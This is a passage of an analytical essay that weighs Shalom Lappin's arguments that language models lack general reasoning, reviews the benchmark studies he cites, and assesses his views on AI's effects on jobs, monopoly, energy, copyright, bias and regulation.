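*Humans vs Vision-Language Models* (Ilinykh, Jang and colleagues, 2026), which Lappin co-authored, compares stories that people and five models wrote for the same 60 sequences of film images. It scores each story on five measures: how strongly it keeps returning to the same few characters and things, how varied the links between passages are, how often the topic changes, how steadily the characters reappear, and how closely the mentions of characters match the pictures. With a short prompt, the human stories averaged 0.50, and the best models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, about 0.45.

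People did best on every measure except how well the writing matched the pictures, where GPT-4o scored 0.58 and people scored 0.45. The human writers were more willing to go beyond what the images showed.

The difference in the overall score is small. Ilinykh and colleagues also calculated a version that penalises uneven results more heavily, and on that version neither GPT-4o nor Qwen3-VL differed significantly from people. It is also debatable whether the score measures coherence, because it rises when a story changes topic more often, which many readers would call less coherent. Length may also affect the score, since the models wrote 177 words on average and the people 76, and a longer story has room for more characters and objects. A longer prompt brought the lengths closer together, to 203 and 165 words. GPT-4o then scored 0.46 against 0.48 for people, but the other four models scored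 0.41 or less, so length does not fully explain the difference.

The researchers also measured perplexity, which is how unpredictable a text is to a language model. For a text of N words it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word in turn. By Qwen3-VL's estimate, the human stories had a perplexity of 13.58, as if each word were a choice among 13 or 14 equally likely ones. The other models' stories had values between 3.12 and 4.31. Lappin suggests that this may support the intuition that human writing is more original and shows deeper understanding. It is weak support. LLMs learn to produce probable text, so it is no surprise that other LLMs find their text predictable, and a random list of words would be less predictable than any story.

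The evidence on inference comes from *MSciNLI* (Sadat and Caragea, 2024). Sadat and Caragea collected pairs of sentences from papers in five fields of computing and removed linking words such as "However" and "Therefore". The task was to decide whether the second sentence contrasted with the first, drew a conclusion from it, restated or specified it, or had nothing to do with it. Out of 100, experts scored 89.33 and people without training in the field scored 79.78. RoBERTa, a small transformer trained on the task, scored 77.21. Llama-2, a general LLM with 13 billion parameters, scored 51.77 after seeing four worked examples.

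The human scores are estimates from a small sample, and the non-experts' scores varied enough that RoBERTa may have done as well as they did. The test also favours experts, because Sadat and Caragea kept only the pairs for which most of their expert annotators agreed with the label that the missing linking word implied.

Lappin's main claim is that performance drops quickly outside the training domain, but the study gives this little support. RoBERTa usually lost only a few points when trained on one field and tested on another. In *A MISMATCHED Benchmark for Scientific Natural Language Inference*, Shaik, Sadat and colleagues (2025) trained small models only on computing papers and tested them on the more distant fields of psychology, engineering and public health. RoBERTa's score fell by between 0.7 and 2.8 points, depending on its training data, while the score of the best model, SciBERT,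 rose slightly, from 77.38 to 78.17.

Other results in the same study support Lappin's view better. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given only four examples, scored about 63. When Shaik and colleagues hid the first sentence of each pair, RoBERTa still scored 54.64, although guessing among four equally common answers would give about 25. The drop from 78.11 shows, as they concluded, that the model needs both sentences, but a score so far above chance also suggests that the wording of the second sentence gives away many of the answers. Lappin suspects models of using this kind of clue.

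### Medical images and planning problems

Lappin's third body of evidence concerns diagnosis. In 2025, Albaqshi and colleagues gave LLMs quizzes from neurology journals, reworded so that the models could not simply remember the answers. Claude 3.5 did best of the models and beat two of the three human experts. It scored 76.8 per cent both with and without the brain scans. For all but one of the models, the scans made no significant difference.

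Stronger models show a similar pattern. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* covers eight models and 233 questions from the Japanese radiology board examination, all of which came with images. OpenAI's o3 answered 72 per cent correctly with the images and 67 per cent without them. The images significantly helped only two of the models.

Lappin concludes that such success comes from pattern recognition and not from deep diagnostic reasoning. The results show that the models made little use of the scans, but this doesn't establish his conclusion, because working out a disease from a written list of symptoms is a large part of what doctors mean by diagnosis. The results are also hard to reconcile with his claim in Quillette that AI recognises abnormalities in X-rays far more efficiently than human diagnosticians. That may be true of networks built for the purpose,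 but these tests don't show it for general LLMs.

One model, however, did well on a test of medical diagnosis. In *Diagnostic performance of large language models on the NEJM image challenge*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 200 quiz items from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. OpenAI's o4-mini-high scored over 90 per cent whether it was given the text, the image or both. Lappin rightly warns that some of the items may have been in its training data. He also says it beat four human experts, but three of them were medical students.

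On planning, Lappin relies on *A Knapsack by Any Other Name* (Duchnowski, Pavlick and Koller, 2025), which uses three classic problems that are NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method solves every large case quickly. One is graph colouring, where the solver must colour a network of points with as few colours as possible so that no two connected points match. A second version presents the same problem as an everyday task, in which a teacher wants to split four students into as few groups as possible without putting friends together. Student 1 is friends with 3 and 4, and student 2 is friends with 4, so the answer is two groups, 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. A third version inverts the rule so that points that are *not* connected must have different colours, and the researchers changed the connections to keep the right answer the same.

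If a model reasons about the structure of a problem, the wording should matter little. Given one worked example with its steps written out, GPT-4o solved 60 per cent of the textbook colouring problems, about 55 per cent of those put in everyday terms and under 1 per cent of the inverted ones. Its accuracy also fell as the problems grew. Lappin presents this fall alongside the effect of rewording, but the charts he reproduces show it for the textbook versions, so it is not evidence that the model struggles with unfamiliar wording. NP-hard problems get harder for any solver as they grow, and the researchers did not test people.

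A better comparison is a simple rule that colours the points with the most connections first and never revises a choice. The rule solved 98 per cent of the colouring problems, so GPT-4o did badly even by modest standards.

Lappin leaves out the study's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, solved every textbook colouring problem and about 97 per cent of the everyday ones, but only 38 per cent of the inverted ones. On the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, it did slightly better on the inverted version. Duchnowski and colleagues found large swings in the performance of such models but no consistent drop, and they still saw no robust reasoning mechanism. When they read 100 of R1's failed attempts to solve problems without outside software, they found that 93 had run out of space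 before settling on an answer, which is a real limitation but a different one from not recognising the problem.

### What mathematics does to the argument

Most of this evidence is old for this field. BERT dates from 2018, Llama-2 from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024. Lappin's account of what AI does in mathematics is also hard to reconcile with his conclusion.

In Quillette, Lappin credited the models with proofs that human mathematicians had failed to find. Proving a difficult theorem usually requires finding a long series of steps, each following from earlier ones, and avoiding many approaches that fail. This is close to what people ordinarily mean by deep reasoning and planning.

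The 2026 paper does not discuss these proofs. It attributes the models' success mainly to "sophisticated pattern recognition", although Lappin had denied a year earlier that such proofs were simple variations on old patterns. The two claims are consistent only if recognising patterns can lead to something new.

Lappin could fairly reply that mathematics is a familiar domain, because models train on a great deal of it. But if a proof that human mathematicians had not managed to find counts as familiar, "outside the training domain" no longer describes a tight limit. The reply also risks circularity. Companies rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders can seldom measure how far a task lies from it. If they call a task familiar whenever a model succeeds and unfamiliar whenever it fails, no result could count against the claim.

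"Pattern recognition" is not much of a limit by itself either. It describes a method, and nobody has shown what the method cannot achieve. If the models do find proofs by recognising patterns in a very large number of earlier arguments, then pattern recognition can do what everyone used to call deep reasoning.

Part of Lappin's case still holds. Models can excel at one task and be unreliable at another that looks easier, and a change of wording can expose this. The inverted colouring problems did so even for a reasoning model, though results from 2025 don't settle whether the best models of late 2026 have the same weakness. Made-up claims are also unusually easy to catch in mathematics, because mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. There is no such checker for a lawyer's brief or a plan for a hospital. Lappin called the verification of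 LLM output one of the major challenges for AI, and it may remain one even after his doubts about reasoning no longer apply.

### Aircraft and birds

Lappin compared LLMs with aircraft to defend them, but if people should judge a machine's usefulness by what it does and not by how it does it, they should judge its dangers the same way. An aircraft's inability to perch on a branch does not limit the damage it can do in a war. Several findings in the 2026 paper are differences between models and people that likewise do not make the models safer, such as writing more predictable stories than people do or letting a picture affect their rating of a sentence.

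Lappin argues that language models lack general reasoning and planning. He does not argue outright that machines cannot be dangerous if they work differently from people. That difference would not be reassuring in itself, but a missing ability can be, if the evidence shows that it is missing and that a machine would need it to do serious harm. Small puzzles and pairs of sentences from scientific papers provide little evidence of whether a model could pursue a harmful goal over several weeks or break into a computer network.

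A machine also need not show all three of Lappin's signs of general intelligence to be dangerous. Bostrom's paperclip machine pursues its goal very effectively, and the thought experiment works just as well if the machine has no will of its own. Lappin already grants that current models are goal-directed. His remaining claim is that they plan badly outside familiar domains, and each new generation of models is a new test of that claim.

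## Which dangers does Lappin consider real, and what should governments do?

A language model can take over part of someone's job without deep reasoning. In 2017 Dubhashi and Lappin described only one danger from AI as real, that automation would destroy jobs and widen inequality. They did not discuss people deliberately using AI to cause harm.

Lappin's 2025 book has a chapter on the real dangers, "Risks Actual", followed by one on public policy, as the table of contents in Perlego's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Revolution* shows. His list of dangers is longer than it was in 2017. According to Taylor & Francis' *Urgent policy actions needed to address real AI threats, scientist reveals*, the publisher's announcement, it now includes company monopolies, environmental damage, biased decisions, disinformation and the use of creative work without permission.

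### Jobs and inequality

Dubhashi and Lappin relied mainly on two books, *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee and *Rise of the Robots* by Martin Ford. From these they concluded that automation had begun to threaten highly educated people, such as accountants and medical and legal consultants. They cited various reports that up to half of all jobs in countries like the United States and Sweden could disappear within a few decades. They wrote that most of the gains would go to the people who design, build, sell and own the systems, and that governments had no plausible plan for the upheaval.

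Dubhashi and Lappin did not name the reports, and they gave only the top of a very wide range of estimates. The best-known estimate of this size came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford, who calculated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation. With other machine learning researchers, they judged whether computers could take over each of 70 occupations, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to 702. Their figure reflects what machines might become able to do, and is not a forecast of lost jobs. In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn objected that people in the same occupation do different tasks, many of them hard to automate. When they allowed for this, the share of jobs at high risk fell to 9 per cent.

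Dubhashi and Lappin did answer the usual objection, that new technology creates new jobs, as when farm workers moved to factories. They replied, following Brynjolfsson and McAfee, that AI is a general-purpose technology, one that affects many parts of the economy at once. But Kishtainy (2025) points out in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that steam and electricity were general-purpose technologies too, and that people still had work after both. A better reply, which Dubhashi and Lappin also reported, is that no kind of employment is immune. If machines can do the new jobs too, those jobs need not go to people.

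They also cited the economist David Autor on deep changes in the economy's structure. But Autor's paper, *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, argues that commentators exaggerate how far machines replace workers and overlook how often machines make workers more productive. The paper supports a prediction of upheaval better than one of mass unemployment.

Upheaval can do serious harm even if new jobs eventually replace the old ones, because they may come too late for a whole generation. After power looms arrived in Britain, the weekly wage of hand weavers fell from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820, according to Knowable Magazine. Factory work paid about 120 pence throughout, so a weaver who found one of the new jobs earned half of what weavers had earned in 1806. Factory workers' real wages grew little before 1835. Lappin has since returned to the comparison in a Quillette essay, which argues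 that the digital revolution is not remaking the world as the industrial one did.

In 2017 Lappin and Dubhashi called partnerships between people and machines a hopeful avenue for the short to medium term, but not an adequate solution. They said that the strongest chess player was a team of humans using computers, and that a doctor with IBM's Watson system would do better than either alone. They were right to be cautious. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little, and IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022.

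The evidence that AI can do paid work has become much stronger. In October 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced the *Remote Labor Index*, which measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2. This does not mean that AI can do 41 per cent of jobs, because freelance projects come with a clear brief and a finished product, while most jobs also involve colleagues, customers and tasks that nobody has written down. An employer also has to identify the 59 per cent of results that fall short. But an increase this large in 13 months leaves governments much less time than the "few decades" given in the 2017 article.

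Evidence about employment itself is weaker and mostly older. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Two months later, researchers at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution found no discernible disruption to the American labour market as a whole. Both findings can be true, because employers can stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone. Neither study covers the period in which agents improved most.

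Lappin calls for substantial public investment in services and alternative forms of employment. A government could, for example, pay for more nurses, carers and teaching assistants, whose work depends on physical presence and personal contact. This would improve services even if AI destroys few jobs. It would be difficult to fund, however, because governments raise much of their revenue from wages, which would shrink as the spending grew. They would therefore have to tax the profits from AI more heavily.

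The economist Paul Krugman argues that the America of the 1950s and 1960s, with its steeply progressive taxes and strong antitrust policy, would probably have contained the damage from AI. Today, he writes, a handful of billionaires have enormous wealth and political influence, which will make the damage worse. If he is right, the billionaires best able to fund Lappin's programme also have the most power to block it.

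### Companies and universities

Lappin first objected to monopoly because of its effect on research. In his 2024 article, he pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion adjustable weights, GPT-3 had 175 billion, and GPT-4 was thought to be six times larger than GPT-3. Only large technology companies can afford to train such models, so most researchers elsewhere become their clients, adapting finished models to particular tasks with a little extra training. Questions without commercial value get less attention, such as how to learn from small amounts of data, how to build networks that people can understand, and how machine learning compares with human learning.

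The book reports that companies produced 32 major machine learning models in 2022 and universities produced three, the same numbers given in Stanford University's *AI Index Report* for 2023. The report's next edition counted 51 notable models from companies in 2023, 15 from universities and 21 from collaborations between the two. Companies were still far ahead, but universities produced more than the 2022 figure would suggest. These counts also don't measure the gap in computing power, which matters more to Lappin's argument.

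Some companies now let anyone download a model's weights, so outside researchers can examine and alter the model. This addresses part of Lappin's complaint. But the company has already chosen the design and the training data, and universities still cannot afford to test a different design at the same scale.

In 2024 Lappin proposed smaller models that learn from less data, which more laboratories could afford to build. This is a sensible research aim, but it would not break a monopoly if larger models remained better at most things customers want. Lappin looks to regulation to break monopolies.

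### Electricity

Lappin reports that training GPT-4 took about 50 gigawatt-hours of electricity. OpenAI has not published a figure, but a rough calculation gives a similar result. Outside analysts have estimated that OpenAI used about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. If each chip and its share of the server drew 0.8 kilowatts, 95 days of training would need

25,000 × 0.8 kW × 24 hours × 95 days = 45.6 million kilowatt-hours,

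or 45.6 gigawatt-hours, and cooling would bring the total to about 50. An American household uses roughly 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so this would supply about 4,800 households, which fits the publisher's comparison with "thousands".

Taylor & Francis also give a figure of up to "100 megawatts per hour" for chip factories. A megawatt is already a rate of energy use, so "per hour" makes no sense here, and the figure presumably means a steady 100 megawatts. A factory running at that rate all year would use 876 gigawatt-hours, over 17 times the energy used to train GPT-4. Chip factories also use toxic chemicals and vast amounts of water.

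Training a single model is a small part of the problem. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*. That is 9,700 times Lappin's figure for GPT-4, though it includes much computing that has nothing to do with AI. In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected annual use of 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*.

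Lappin is right that data centres' demand for electricity is large and growing fast, although they still use less than 2 per cent of the world's electricity. How much harm they do depends on where the electricity comes from and whether local grids can meet the demand. Smaller models would help only if people did not respond to lower prices by using AI much more.

### Copyright

Developers train their models on books, articles and pictures, usually without asking the creators. Lappin wants the law to require copyright holders' consent as a minimum, and to make companies publish a list of their training materials. The list supports the consent requirement, because authors who don't know that a company has used their work can't refuse or ask for payment.

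American courts have not gone this far. In June 2025 two judges in California found that AI companies' training on books was fair use, an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. One of them added that such copying would often be illegal. In September 2026 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a rival's summaries of legal cases to train its own search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026) describes these cases and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, which received final approval in July 2026.

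The settlement, which pays roughly $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books, concerns pirated copies, so it supports Lappin's position less than it may seem to. The judge had ruled that Anthropic could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. An author whose book is used this way receives a share of the price of one copy and has no right to refuse. Lappin's rule would probably need new legislation in the United States.

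European law is closer to what he wants. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including the main data collections and the websites from which they took most text. This summary is much less detailed than a list of every work. The companies must also respect copyright holders who have formally reserved their rights. Authors therefore have to object if they don't want their work used, whereas Lappin would require companies to ask them first.

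A strict consent requirement could strengthen the monopolies that Lappin wants to weaken, because universities and small firms cannot negotiate with every large publisher the way a company with billions of dollars can. Collective licences might avoid this. Radio stations already pay a single organisation for the right to play many musicians' songs, and a similar body could charge AI developers according to their size.

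### Bias and disinformation

Lappin warns about bias where AI helps to decide who gets medical care, a job, a loan or a university place. Such bias can arise without anyone intending it. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the program underestimated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. They could find the fault because they had the program's predictions and the patients' records. Outsiders seldom have both, which is a good argument for giving regulators access to both.

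Lappin fears that disinformation will make people lose the shared beliefs that hold public life together, and that "doubt, recrimination, and chaos" will follow. So far the evidence is less alarming. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan studied 78 uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024 and found no intention to deceive in half of them. For the deceptive uses, they thought that cheap methods without AI would usually have worked as well. Better fakes may change this, but disinformation also depends on people wanting to believe it.

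Lappin thinks self-regulation by technology companies has failed, and he wants governments to act against disinformation and hate speech while protecting free expression. The law could do this by ordering companies to remove particular kinds of post, or by requiring them to examine how their services spread harmful material and to reduce the risk. The European Union's Digital Services Act does some of both. The largest platforms must assess and reduce these risks, and can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

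Critics say either method threatens free speech. A writer in Quillette, which publishes Lappin's essays, objects that Australia's proposed Digital Duty of Care laws would give regulators sweeping powers over online content and set a dangerous precedent for other countries. The objection is strongest against rules on disinformation, because false statements are often legal and somebody has to decide what is false. Companies will also remove too much if they face large fines for leaving posts up and none for taking them down. Rules that require companies to label AI-generated pictures or close networks of fake accounts threaten free speech less, because officials can enforce them without deciding whether an opinion is true.

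### Rules that cross borders

Lappin thinks individual countries lack the resources and powers to control the largest technology companies. In the book, he proposes international regulation, possibly enforced through trade agreements. He had compared different countries' laws in a November 2024 lecture, looking at what each government wanted to achieve and whether it had succeeded, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Understanding the AI Revolution*.

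Trade agreements are attractive because they come with penalties. Countries could agree to apply common rules on, say, training data. If one let its companies break the rules, the others could raise tariffs or restrict those companies' access to their markets. The agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada already does something similar for labour rights. If a factory in Mexico stops its workers from organising, the United States can withdraw the low tariffs on that factory's goods.

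Such an agreement would be hard to reach because most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, and each government regards its own as a source of national strength. Trade pressure can also discourage regulation. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. A small country that relies on exports to the United States could lose more from such tariffs than it would gain from regulating chatbots.

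Single jurisdictions have done more than Lappin's argument would suggest. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires such reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. An Illinois law will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Companies seldom want to give up markets of this size, so a state can influence what they do elsewhere.

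Lappin's doubts about enforcement still have some basis. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and it caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. These three laws also deal mainly with severe accidents and misuse, and do little about monopoly, copyright or jobs.

### Do extreme risks distract from present ones?

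According to the summary published with Lappin's October 2025 essay in Quillette, hyperbole about AGI distracts from real threats. A year earlier, Queen Mary University of London's *Professor Shalom Lappin to release new book on understanding artificial intelligence* said that misleading media narratives play down AI's environmental and social harms. Other academics agree, including Mueller, who argues in *The Myth of AGI* that fears of AGI distort the governance of digital technology.

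Researchers have tested the claim that warnings about human extinction distract people from AI's present harms. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's survival became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and disinformation, which remained their greater concern. The experiments measured opinions only just after reading, and legislatures may face a sharper trade-off because their time is limited. Yet California has legislated on both kinds of risk. In 2024 it passed a law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the next year it passed SB 53, which covers catastrophic risks.

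The two kinds of danger also overlap. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, agrees with Lappin that fears of malicious superintelligence have overshadowed economic and political risks. But he examines the risk that human-level AGI could concentrate the world economy in very few hands and break democratic institutions. That is an extreme form of the monopoly and inequality that Lappin fears, and it depends on a technology Lappin does not expect soon. A government that shares Lappin's worries about the power of AI companies therefore also has reason to ask how capable their systems will become.
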